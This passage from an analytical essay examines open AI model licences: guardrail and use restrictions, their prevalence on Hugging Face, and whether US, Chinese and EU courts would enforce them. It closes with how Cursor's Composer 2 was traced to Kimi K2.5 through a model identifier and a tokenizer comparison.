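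Under the 2025 text of NVIDIA's Open Model License, a user who disabled a safety guardrail lost the licence automatically unless they replaced it with a substantially similar one suited to their use. This rule is more practical for a business than Meta's. A hospital might want a model to discuss drug doses that it was originally trained not to discuss, and could add its own checks in place of the refusals. Under Meta's wording, the hospital would arguably be in breach however good its checks were.

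Guardrail terms are closer to safety regulation than most licence terms are, because they require the user to keep a particular protection in place. They add little against criminals, since anyone who strips a model's safeguards to write malware is already breaking the ban on malware. They may work better on a large host, whose customers can test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

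Restrictions can pile up when developers build on each other's models. NVIDIA offers one model in its online catalogue under its trial terms and its Open Model License. It also lists Apache 2.0, Google's Gemma terms and the Gemma prohibited-use policy, presumably because the model contains some of Gemma. The duty to pass on restrictions has evidently worked here, but a careful user now has to read five documents.

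### Research-only terms

A developer that rules out commercial use can publish the weights for scientists to study and still sell the model to everyone else. These terms are popular with small projects. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) studied an online tool that generates customised RAILs, and found that people chose the research-only type more often than the open or proprietary types.

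Research-only terms do little on their own to prevent misuse. Most commercial uses are harmless, and someone who harasses people without being paid is not using the model commercially. Cohere, a Canadian developer, restricts both commercial use and misuse by attaching an acceptable use addendum to a standard non-commercial licence.

### Bans on training other models

The Llama 3 licence kept Llama 2's ban on using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models. Meta was probably trying mainly to prevent distillation. The ban had no obvious safety purpose, because it covered a harmless translation model just as it covered a dangerous one, and it exempted only models in Meta's own family.

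Meta removed the ban on training other models on Llama's outputs with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, three months after Llama 3. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows the whole clause struck out. Developers who distribute a model trained on Llama's outputs must now begin its name with "Llama". In Meta's example, a developer uses Llama 3.1 to write a synthetic dataset, trains a separate model on it and releases the result as "Llama Xxxx". If the new model contains none of Llama's weights, the developer doesn't need the "Built with Llama" notice that applies to products containing Llama.

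The change turned a prohibition into something more like an advertising requirement. It probably still discourages the strongest competitors, because Google is unlikely to call its model Llama, though a small laboratory may not mind doing so.

Meta's explanation of the old ban is also broader than the ban. The Llama 3 clause refers to "any other large language model", while Meta tells developers in its FAQ that the Llama 2 and 3 licences restrict training any AI model, "LLM or otherwise". If someone used Llama 3 to label photographs by their captions and then trained a small image classifier on the labels, the licence seems to allow it, but a developer who relied on the FAQ would conclude that it doesn't.

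### How common use restrictions are

Two studies counted licences on Hugging Face. One, by McDuff and colleagues, looked at 1,704,180 model repositories in 2025 and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1% (roughly 79,000) used a licence with behavioural-use clauses, the study's term for use restrictions, and 61.5% (roughly 400,000) used an open-source licence from the MIT, Apache, BSD or GPL families. McDuff and colleagues count any licence with behavioural-use clauses as a RAIL, so the 12.1% includes the Llama and Gemma licences as well as those from the BigScience family.

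McDuff and colleagues present these figures as evidence of growing adoption, which may well be right for the number of models but perhaps not for the share. They cite their earlier study, in which restricted licences went from almost nothing in mid-2022 to more than 20% of models 18 months later. If the two counts are comparable, the share had fallen by about two fifths by 2025.

The licence-writing tool gives some idea of what people want to forbid. Its users created 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025, excluding obvious tests. Each licence included ten compulsory clauses, and users could add up to fifteen others. About half of the users customised the list. Those who did favoured clauses against deception, law-breaking and malware, and were least interested in those about injury or death. McDuff and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text generator killing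 anyone, and expect such clauses to become more common as AI controls more robots. The tool's users had already decided that they wanted a RAIL, so their choices are no guide to the views of developers in general.

Chae and colleagues took a much smaller sample, the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026, and read each model's documentation. An explicit licence was given for 425 models, but only 106, or 21.2% of the sample, referred to an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences covered 307 models, or 61.4% of the sample, and 223 of those used Apache 2.0.

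The first figure of about 61% is a share of licensed models and the second is a share of all 500, so the two can't be compared directly. Among the licensed models in the second study, 72% had permissive licences and 25% had an AUP. Use restrictions were therefore about twice as common among the most popular models as among licensed models in general, assuming the roughly eight months between the counts made little difference. A few large developers probably explain this, as Meta and Google made many of the most-downloaded models and attached policies to them. Chae and colleagues counted before Gemma 4 was released, so the figure of 21.2% may since have fallen.

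The figure also leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy, but neither the models' licences nor their accompanying documentation mentions it. Counting it would have almost doubled the share with an AUP, to about 40%.

### Why a policy beside an Apache licence may bind no one

Chae and colleagues had a good reason to exclude Alibaba's policy, because Apache 2.0 does not require someone who downloads a Qwen model under that licence to follow a policy on the developer's website. Section 2 of the licence grants the right to use, change and share the work, without limiting the purpose. Section 4 sets conditions for passing the work on, such as including a copy of the licence and marking changed files.

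For the policy to bind this person, they would have to agree to it separately, and downloading a file does not involve doing so. They may not even know that the policy exists. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them. (They also cite Section 9 of Apache 2.0 for the point that nobody has to accept the licence. That section is actually about warranties that a distributor may offer to its own customers, but the licence indeed has no acceptance step.)

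A user who has read the policy is in much the same position. Alibaba could normally withhold permission from anyone who refused its conditions, but it has already given everyone permission through Apache 2.0. The sanctions that Chae and colleagues list for the Qwen policy include warnings and removal, which make sense for customers with an account on Alibaba's own service but not for someone running Qwen on a laptop without one.

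The remedy is simple to draft. Meta and Google each wrote a sentence into their licence that made the policy part of the agreement, and Chae and colleagues propose a rewritten Apache licence with the policy attached. The rewritten licence is no longer Apache 2.0, so a company that has approved Apache 2.0 for all its engineers would have to review it. Some developers prefer to keep the standard licence and accept that their policy is only a request. Microsoft, for example, releases its Phi models under open-source licences and includes guidance on obeying the law and taking care with high-risk uses.

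Other developers have switched between licences with and without use restrictions. DeepSeek restricted use in its V3 licence but released R1 under the standard MIT licence. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released first under a RAIL, then under an open-source licence, and then under a RAIL again. McDuff and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about clauses that no one has standardised or tested in court.

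### The case for writing the list anyway

The best argument for Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) is that a written list of prohibited uses changes what ordinary developers and companies do without anyone having to go to court.

One benefit is a shared set of norms. BigScience wrote its licence after several conversations among its participants and then invited public comments. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, yjernite called the licence a starting point for further discussion, and the first person to reply objected to one clause. Developers have since settled on fairly similar lists of restrictions. McDuff and colleagues found that most licences draw their clauses from a pool of about 25 and that some are worded almost identically. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licence still rules out unethical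 use.

A licence also informs people of the restrictions on a model's use. Engineers may never open a developer's ethics page, but many large companies have staff who check the licence of everything the company uses. The *BigScience RAIL Guide* from SK Telecom, a Korean telephone company, lists the forbidden uses, explains that derivative models must have the same restrictions, and tells staff who are building a service on a language model to consult the company's open-source office. An engineer there would learn about the ban on discriminatory uses without any threat from BigScience.

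Others can also use the list to justify action. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites such as Hugging Face could remove models repeatedly linked to misuse, and a host can close a customer's account. A written rule makes such decisions easier to defend if the company also explains them, but many companies have not done so. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reviewed ten leading developers and found that only three disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification when they took action.

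Some lawyers and programmers doubt that the drafters were serious about enforcement. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a close reading of the licence, questions how much of the licence's purpose was "expressing ethical concern as opposed to really going after unethical uses". The author accepts that the gaps may be drafting accidents but thinks the terms could have done more. Supporters could fairly reply that a licence can set norms and give notice without being perfectly drafted. Removal, however, requires someone to detect the misuse, and McDuff and colleagues themselves consider the tools for this "severely lacking".

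### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known test of a use restriction came in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at People's Liberation Army institutes, had used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated its acceptable use policy.

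The shared norm was clear enough in this case that Meta could readily disown the project without any argument over whether it accepted military use. The researchers probably knew about the ban too, since they were professionals and it was in a public document. They used Llama anyway, and Meta had no practical way to stop them. It cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model, and terminating the licence would have meant telling a foreign military institute to delete the model from its own machines. Özcan and colleagues conclude from this episode that access to the weights is a more pressing concern for governance than the legal restrictions on them.

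Meta also made an exception to the ban that month. According to TechRadar, Meta offered Llama to US government agencies and their contractors for national security work, with partners including Lockheed Martin, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle. Oracle was using the model to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* lists further uses in logistics and in tracking terrorists' finances. Meta kept the general ban in its 2025 Llama 4 policy and still considers requests for forbidden uses case by case.

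The ban on military use now works more like a permit system run by Meta. It seems to have had some effect on the American contractors, which used Llama for defence openly and with Meta's agreement, although they might have waited for permission for other reasons. It had no visible effect on the Chinese researchers. One case involving a state-backed institute is not enough to judge how thousands of ordinary companies respond to the same list, and a company like SK Telecom is a fairer test.

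## Whether a court would enforce the clause

If a large company knowingly ignores a licence, the developer's last resort is a lawsuit. No developer is known to have brought one to enforce an open model licence. Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction in court, and no such case has come to light since. AI companies mostly appear in court as defendants. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) mapped 139 American copyright suits against them as of 31 August.

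A lawyer therefore has to reason from older cases about model trains, phone listings and song lyrics. In the United States, the argument for enforcement has five steps. The developer must own something it can license. The user must have broken a limit on what the licence permits, or at least a promise in it. If the user broke only a promise, the user must have agreed to it. Federal copyright law must not override that agreement. Finally, the court must be able to order a worthwhile remedy.

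The answers to the legal questions differ among three kinds of clause. The first requires a company above a threshold to get permission or pay, as in the Llama 4 and Kimi K3 licences. The second is a duty to display a label, as in Kimi K2's licence. The third bans harmful uses, such as harassment under OpenRAIL-M.

### Who owns the weights

A copyright licence permits copying that would otherwise be unlawful. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, copyright law lets anyone copy them, including the large companies to which the clause denies permission. Henderson and Lemley think that probably nobody owns a copyright in model weights in the United States.

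One question is whether model weights have a human author, as American copyright requires. The Copyright Office will not register a picture made only by typing a prompt. It compares the prompt to instructions for a hired artist, because the person describes what they want and the machine determines how to carry it out. A developer is in a similar position because it picks the training data and the method, but an automated process, not an employee, sets each of the model's billions of weights.

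The other problem is that weights are functional. Copyright protects expression but not processes, systems or methods of operation, however valuable. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) traces this rule to an 1879 case in which the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not extend to the system. Weights make a machine turn inputs into outputs, and nobody reads them for what they express. McCabe considers the exclusion a deliberate choice to keep useful methods open to competitors, and concludes that judges should not treat it as a gap to fill.

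The best counter-argument compares weights to ordinary software. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), a federal appeals court held that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes, even though people cannot read it. Like Franklin, a host that runs Kimi K3 copies the whole file exactly. Defendants who have won by arguing that what they copied was functional generally copied something smaller, such as an interface, and wrote the rest themselves. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of source code that a person wrote, while weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote.

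Their reply is convincing for most of training but may be weaker for the last stages, when staff write example answers by hand and decide in some detail what tone and character the model should have. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* reports that the Copyright Office decides case by case and accepts that people can hold copyright in their creative selection, arrangement or modification of AI-generated material. A developer could present its fine-tuning in those terms. But the Office was writing about outputs such as texts and images, and it looks for human work that someone can perceive in the result, which is hard to find in a file of numerical weights.

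A developer could also claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. American law protects a compilation only if someone used a little creativity in choosing or arranging its contents, and many developers start from the same web crawl and filter it automatically. Even if the dataset were creative enough, the developer would have to show that the model is substantially similar to it. A developer could get around these problems by writing some text in-house and training the model to memorise it, so that the weights contained a work it plainly owned. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone would try this in court, because it would support the writers and artists who argue that AI models contain copies of their work.

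Developers probably do own the software that they publish with the weights, but this gives them little control over users, who can run the same weights with other software.

Under current American law, the case against copyright in weights looks stronger than the case for it, though no court has decided the question. Meta's lawyers may have seen this problem. The Llama 4 licence grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", wording that appears in the discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. The phrase "or other rights" would be useful to Meta if the weights turned out not to be intellectual property, but it may just be a drafting habit.

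Outside court, Meta has asserted copyright with some success. After the first LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets copyright owners ask websites to take down infringing copies. GitHub (2023) applied one of these notices to a network of 403 repositories. In *Legal issue(s)* on Hugging Face, osanseviero passed on a request in which Meta complained of copyright infringement "or improper/unauthorized use", again giving a second ground besides copyright. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people contested the notices.

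A website can remove a file on request without deciding who owns it. An American developer that went to court would face the question of ownership early, because it must apply to register a work before suing over it. The Copyright Office's manuals have called for a human author since 1973, according to a court opinion reprinted in Picker's *Copyright* (2025), a set of law school materials.

### Conditions and covenants

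If a court did recognise a copyright in the weights, the consequences of a breach would depend on whether the clause is a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission to copy, so a user who ignores it copies without permission and infringes the copyright. A covenant is only a promise, and breaking it leads to a contract claim.

The leading case on open licences, Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), concerned free software for controlling model trains. A competitor copied some of the files into a commercial product without the credits and notices that the licence required. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met those terms. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that this wording made the terms conditions, even though Jacobsen charged nothing for the software.

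Two years later, in MDY v. Blizzard, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, made the test harder to meet. MDY sold a bot that played World of Warcraft on a customer's behalf, which the game's terms forbade. The court treated the ban as a covenant. A breach counts as infringement only if it also involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work, and playing with a bot does not. The judges reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

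Both cases support enforcing a size threshold. The Devstral 2 licence gives a company above the limit no rights, so every copy the company makes would infringe. MDY also supports enforcing payment terms, because the court said in a footnote that failure to pay may be a special case, given how closely payment and commercial licensing are connected.

Kimi K2's label requirement is harder to classify as a condition or a covenant. Jacobsen also concerned giving credit, which favours Moonshot. But the credit in that case accompanied the copied files, whereas Moonshot's label appears on the screen of a finished product, further from the act of copying. Moonshot also instructs licensees to display the name but does not clearly make their permission depend on it, and American courts tend to read an unclear term as a covenant.

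The ban on harassment is the hardest restriction to enforce through copyright. Someone who uses a model to harass people copies the weights into memory just as any other user does, and the harm comes from the messages. This closely resembles the use of the bot in MDY. BigScience's duty to pass the restrictions on may be easier to enforce than the restrictions themselves, because a company that leaves them out breaks the licence by distributing the model, and distribution is one of the owner's exclusive rights.

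### Whether a download makes a contract

If copyright doesn't protect the model, the clause can bind only people who agreed to it. Chae and colleagues point out that a copyright licence, unlike a contract, can limit people who never accepted it.

American courts readily enforce clickwrap terms, which a user has to accept by ticking a box or pressing a button, but usually refuse to enforce browsewrap terms, which a website merely links to. Notices beside a sign-in button, which the Ninth Circuit considered in 2025, fall between the two. Henderson and Lemley found that Meta and Stability AI use clickwrap for the official downloads of Llama and Stable Diffusion. A developer that only puts a licence file next to the weights has a weaker claim against a hobbyist who never opened the file.

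Moonshot has a better claim against companies above a threshold. In Register.com v. Verio (2004), an appeals court held a business to terms it had never clicked to accept, because it saw them every time it collected data and kept collecting it. A cloud company that advertises Kimi K3 and has been discussing revenue with Moonshot would struggle to deny that it knew about the licence.

The clause is harder to enforce against a company that got its copy of the model from someone other than the developer. People regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Suppose Larkfield, the invented note-taking company, accepts the Llama 4 licence, fine-tunes the model and supplies it to a phone maker that had 800 million users on the test date. The licence requires Larkfield to include a copy of Meta's agreement, but Larkfield forgets. Meta can sue Larkfield for breach of contract, but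 it has no contract with the phone maker.

Henderson and Lemley note that courts dislike restrictions that follow a product to people who never agreed to them, although some have enforced terms attached to a particular copy of a program. If the phone maker had arranged the transfer to avoid the clause, Meta might accuse it of inducing the breach. If it had acted innocently, Meta would have a claim only against a small company, and not against the large one the threshold was meant for. Mistral's attempt to cover copies from third parties has the same weakness, because the wording binds only companies that agreed to it unless Mistral owns a copyright in the weights.

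### When copyright law overrides the contract

A developer with a contract but no copyright then faces preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, including contract claims. Preemption takes two forms. Express preemption comes from Section 301 of the Copyright Act, which blocks state-law rights equivalent to those of a copyright owner. Courts usually look for an "extra element" that makes the claim different in kind from an infringement claim. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) explains that courts have split over whether the existence of a contract is enough. Conflict preemption is broader and blocks any claim that would interfere with Congress's goals for copyright law.

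Both can apply to uncopyrighted material. This is a problem for developers, because the weaker their claim to own the weights, the more a contract over them looks like an attempt to create a private copyright.

The best precedent for enforcing the clause is ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996). ProCD sold a database of phone listings on CD, at one price for businesses and a lower one for consumers, who had to agree not to use it commercially. Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, enforced the terms even assuming that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract affects only its parties, whereas a copyright binds everyone. ProCD's two prices served much the same purpose as a revenue threshold does now.

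Genius v. Google (2022), by contrast, weighs against enforcement. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions through an intermediary in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the songs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which is a copyright owner's right. The court ruled by summary order, which does not bind later courts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

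In X v. Bright Data (2024), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, went further. Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. X did not own its users' posts, and Alsup, relying on conflict preemption, found that its standard terms would create a "private copyright system" that competed with the one Congress enacted. Guy Rub, a law professor, welcomed the ruling in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. He observed that conflict preemption avoids the many Ninth Circuit decisions that refused to apply express preemption to contracts. Alsup later let X proceed with an amended claim that the scraping had damaged its servers. No appeal ruling is known.

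Another judge in the same district, Trina Thompson, reached a different result on 30 March 2026. Reddit had sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its forums to train Claude, and Anthropic argued that Reddit's contract claim was really a copyright claim. Thompson held that Reddit's limits on commercial scraping went beyond anything in copyright law and sent the case back to a state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). Her ruling settled which court should hear the case, so Anthropic can probably still raise preemption there as a defence. Meta's Llama licences choose California law and courts, so this disagreement is directly relevant to them.

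The outcome for a model licence would depend on which of these cases a judge followed. The table gives the likely results, assuming the user agreed to the terms and nobody owns copyright in the weights.

| Clause | As in ProCD | As in Genius | As in X v. Bright Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated fee above a threshold | Enforceable | Possibly enforceable | Doubtful in standard terms |
| Permission above a threshold, which the developer may refuse | Enforceable | Doubtful | Doubtful |
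| A label duty | Enforceable | Doubtful | Uncertain |
| A ban on training competing models | Probably enforceable | Probably unenforceable | Probably unenforceable |
| A ban on harmful use | Enforceable | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable, with exceptions |

A court is more likely to enforce a promise to pay than the other commercial terms because the promise leaves the user free to copy. The developer is claiming only the money the user agreed to pay, and receiving money isn't one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Appeals courts have let claims based on such promises go ahead even for ideas, which no one can copyright. The Sixth Circuit did so in 2001, when two designers said that Taco Bell had used their idea for an advertising character without paying, and the Second Circuit did so in 2012 for an idea for a television series. Weights, like those ideas, may be valuable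 but have no owner. Alsup's ruling is some evidence against this view, because he counted X's wish to charge for its data as a reason to reject its claim.

A ban on competing forbids the use itself. The old Llama ban on training other models closely resembles Genius, because in both cases a company used its terms to stop others from building on text in which it probably owned no copyright. Many developers who defend such bans also say that fair use allows them to train on other people's work, which makes their position awkward. McCabe would not reject these contracts automatically but wants judges to examine them closely where they create exclusive control over something that copyright leaves free.

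Competition law is another obstacle. In Lasercomb v. Reynolds (1990), a software licence barred the customer from writing a competing program for 99 years, and the court refused to enforce the copyright because the owner had misused it. Courts are also more suspicious of a company that deals only with those who promise not to compete than of one that simply refuses to deal.

Most scale clauses fall between a fee and a ban. None of the seven licences compared earlier states a price in the clause, so strictly they contain no promise to pay, and Meta may refuse a company at any price. Henderson and Lemley argue similarly about research-only terms that a developer who wanted payment could ask for it directly, whereas a restriction on use excludes some people whatever they offer. A clause that set a fee for companies above 20 million dollars would probably be easier to enforce than one that leaves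 everything to negotiation.

The difficulty largely disappears once the company signs a separate agreement. Alsup stressed that he was dealing with standard terms for hundreds of millions of people, and he distinguished them from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate. An agreement between Moonshot and Microsoft would be a negotiated contract. A scale clause may thus be useful to a developer mainly because it gets large companies to negotiate, even if the clause would be hard to defend in court.

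Bans on harmful use could avoid preemption on a separate ground, because the developer is objecting to what the user did to other people. A ban on impersonation protects privacy and reputation, and a ban on malware protects public safety. Copyright law doesn't deal with these interests, so a judge could well find that they supply the extra element. Alsup likewise accepted that copyright law doesn't displace state privacy laws. Henderson and Lemley think that judges should enforce such terms on policy grounds, unless the developer is using them as cover for a commercial restriction. They also see exceptions among the usual bans. For example, a developer that sued a user for infringing a third party's copyright would face the same preemption problem as in Genius.

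Much of what these lists forbid is already illegal, so the authorities can act against it regardless of the licence. In 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that produced fake sexual images of real people, some with modified open models. The suit sought civil penalties under California's unfair competition law. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach because it lets legislators, rather than companies, decide which uses to forbid.

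Other laws give developers little help, even against people who remove a model's safeguards. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person with lawful access to a computer system does not break the federal hacking statute merely by misusing what they find there, and anyone who downloads open weights has access to the whole model. The DMCA forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing an AI model's guardrails does not violate that ban. Trade secret law does not protect open weights because the developer has published them.

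### What a court could order

Copyright claims bring the strongest remedies. A court can order the infringer to stop and to give up its profits from the infringement, and the owner can sue any infringer, even one that never agreed to the licence. American law also allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, if the owner registered the work in time. But a model is presumably a single work, so these damages would be limited to $150,000, which is very little for a large cloud company.

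For a breach of contract, the developer can normally recover only what it lost. When a company crosses a threshold without permission, the loss is the fee it would have paid. The court would have to estimate that fee, probably from what similar companies have agreed to pay. The 30% that Moonshot reportedly requested from the large cloud companies would be weak evidence until a company agrees to that rate.

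Damages are harder to calculate for a missing label. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor launched a product built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in March 2026 without mentioning the model. Moonshot might have wanted specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires, instead of damages. American courts seldom grant this remedy, but one open-source case may test it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, sued the television maker Vizio under the GPL, a licence that requires companies to share source code. It treated the GPL purely as a contract and asked for the code instead of damages.

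Vizio tried and failed to move the case to federal court by arguing that it was really about copyright. The case was still awaiting trial in a state court when Heather Meeker's *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024) appeared. An order to add a name to a screen would be much easier for a judge to supervise than an order to release source code.

A developer usually loses little from a harmful use, since the victims are other people. It could seek an injunction or terminate the licence, but neither has much effect on an anonymous harasser. Punitive damages are also unlikely. In a suit against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding tool Copilot, programmers alleged breaches of open-source licences. The judge observed that contract cases lead to punitive damages only in extreme circumstances, according to ITPro's *OpenAI dropped from AI copyright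 lawsuit*. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a dismissal in that litigation because of how the programmers had pleaded one of their theories, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, so the ruling offers little guidance on what licence terms are worth.

### China and Europe

Chinese law gives developers a route that does not depend on copyright or contract. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, built a model that turns users' photos and videos into animated characters, and trained it partly on drawings it had artists make by hand. Another company, Yiruike, then added a similar effect to its B612 app. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the two models' architecture and the data in their layers were nearly identical, and Yiruike could not show any substantial difference.

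On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a judgment for Douyin under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on business ethics. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, the judges declined to protect Douyin's model under copyright law but found that the company had invested heavily in it and gained a commercial advantage as a result. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the ruling as the first in China to treat a model's structure and parameters as protected competitive interests.

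Douyin had not offered its model to the public, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a developer publishes the weights and a company exceeds the licence. But the reasoning would suit a scale clause fairly well. If a large Chinese host sold access to Kimi K3 without the required agreement, Moonshot could point to its investment, the host's breach of accepted business practice and the customers it lost. It would not need to prove that the host had clicked to accept the licence. A missing label would make a weaker case. Moonshot probably couldn't bring this kind of claim against a person who used the model for harassment, because that person isn't competing with it. The claim is also of limited use against American cloud companies, unless Moonshot can sue them in a Chinese court.

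EU law has a special right that protects substantial investment in a database, even if making it involved no creativity. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (Sousa e Silva, 2024) gives arguments for and against applying this right to model weights. A database must consist of independent items arranged systematically. Anyone can look up a particular weight in a parameter file, but the number means nothing to a person on its own, which suggests that weights are not independent items. However, the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "database" broadly, and in 2015 it accepted that a printed map could be one.

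Two further rules make it harder to argue that the EU database right covers model weights. The Court of Justice held in 2004 that the right protects investment in collecting existing data, not in creating it, and training creates the weights. The right is also generally available only to people and companies from the EU. Mistral might qualify, but Moonshot and Meta's American parent company probably would not. Copyright is no easier to establish, since EU law requires the author's own intellectual creation, which raises much the same doubts about human authorship as in the United States.

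A contract claim, however, would be stronger in Europe. In a 2015 case between Ryanair and a price-comparison site, the Court of Justice held that the database rules do not stop a company from restricting by contract how others use an unprotected database. Ryanair was therefore freer to set its own terms because it had no property right, which is almost the reverse of Genius. National rules on standard terms and competition still apply. But if a company in France accepted the Devstral 2 licence and then exceeded the revenue limit, Mistral could probably sue for breach without first proving that it owned the weights.

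### Why developers have not sued

Licensors do sue over signed agreements with other businesses. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, the legal data supplier Fastcase sued the AI company Alexi in 2025 for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets, among other claims, alleging that Alexi had used its data beyond the limits of their licence. Open model licences are different partly because a developer that sues may have more to lose than the defendant.

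Henderson and Lemley point out that many developers train on data scraped from other people's websites, possibly in breach of those sites' terms. Preemption is a good defence for these developers, and Anthropic relied on it against Reddit. A developer that sued a host over its own standard terms would have to argue against preemption. If it lost, a judge might rule that nobody owns copyright in weights, which would weaken every licence it had issued. If it won, website owners could cite the ruling against it.

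Sending a legal notice is much less risky for a licensor than suing. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the free-software project Heretic removed its modified versions of Llama after Meta sent it a notice, so no judge had to decide whether Meta owned anything.

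## How breaches are found and settled

Heretic shared its modified Llama models publicly, so Meta could find them just by looking. A company that runs a model inside its own product leaves much less public evidence. To show that the company has broken a scale clause, the developer needs to know that it is above the threshold, uses the model, and has ignored the clause's requirements, such as an agreement or a label. The company's size doesn't matter for a use restriction, but the developer has to know what the company does with the model.

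A company's size is usually the easiest part of a breach to check. Listed companies publish their revenue every quarter, and private ones often tell reporters about strong results. Very few companies come near the 700 million monthly users in Meta's licence, and most of those publicise their user numbers. Low thresholds are harder to police. Thousands of private American firms presumably earn more than Stability AI's threshold of $1 million a year, and outsiders generally can't look up their accounts. Moonshot's K2 terms count the revenue of a single product, which companies with several products rarely publish.

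It is much harder to find out whether a company uses a particular model at all. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) spent seven months looking into American companies' use of Chinese models. In their joint report, they note that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They learned about three companies mostly by requesting documents and briefings from them. A developer has no such power unless it sues and the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents.

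Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details from the answers. Airbnb ran customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 for computing and serving. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or held a commercial agreement with one.

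The lack of an agreement doesn't show that either company broke a licence. Alibaba has released some Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and others with a threshold of 100 million monthly users, so Airbnb might need Alibaba's permission for some versions but not others. Alibaba could probably estimate Airbnb's audience from public figures, but it could not easily learn which version Airbnb had installed.

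### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The third company was Anysphere, which makes the AI code editor Cursor. Its case, which lasted about a day, is the best public example of how a breach of a scale clause might be discovered.

On 19 March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model for use inside its editor. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the launch post called the model "frontier-level" and attributed its gains partly to Cursor's first run of continued pretraining. Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large amount of data. The post did not name the model Cursor had started from.

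A developer known as Fynn identified the model behind Cursor's Composer 2 within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that records what another program sends over the internet. One request contained a model identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Fynn read this as Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning (further training in which the model earns rewards for good results) and remarked that Cursor could at least have renamed it. Fynn's post got 2.6 million views. Fynn also noticed that the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well.

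An identifier is only a name, so it might be left over from an earlier experiment, and a company that wants to hide a model's origin can change it in a minute. Moonshot therefore looked for evidence that was harder to fake. Yulun Du, its head of pretraining, wrote that the team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's, according to King of Computer Media's *Embarrassing! Cursor’s self-developed programming model Composer 2 was caught* (2026).

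A tokenizer splits text into the short pieces, called tokens, that a language model reads. Developers who build their own end up with different sets of tokens, so two unrelated models seldom split a long and varied text identically. An outsider can sometimes test this without access to the model's files, for example by sending it odd strings and comparing the token counts. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so the tokenizer is a good clue to which model another was built from. But Moonshot publishes its tokenizer, and another company could use it for a model trained from scratch. Developers also tend to keep the same tokenizer from one version to the next, so a match may not identify the version or its licence. Du's case was strong because the identifier and the tokenizer pointed to the same model.

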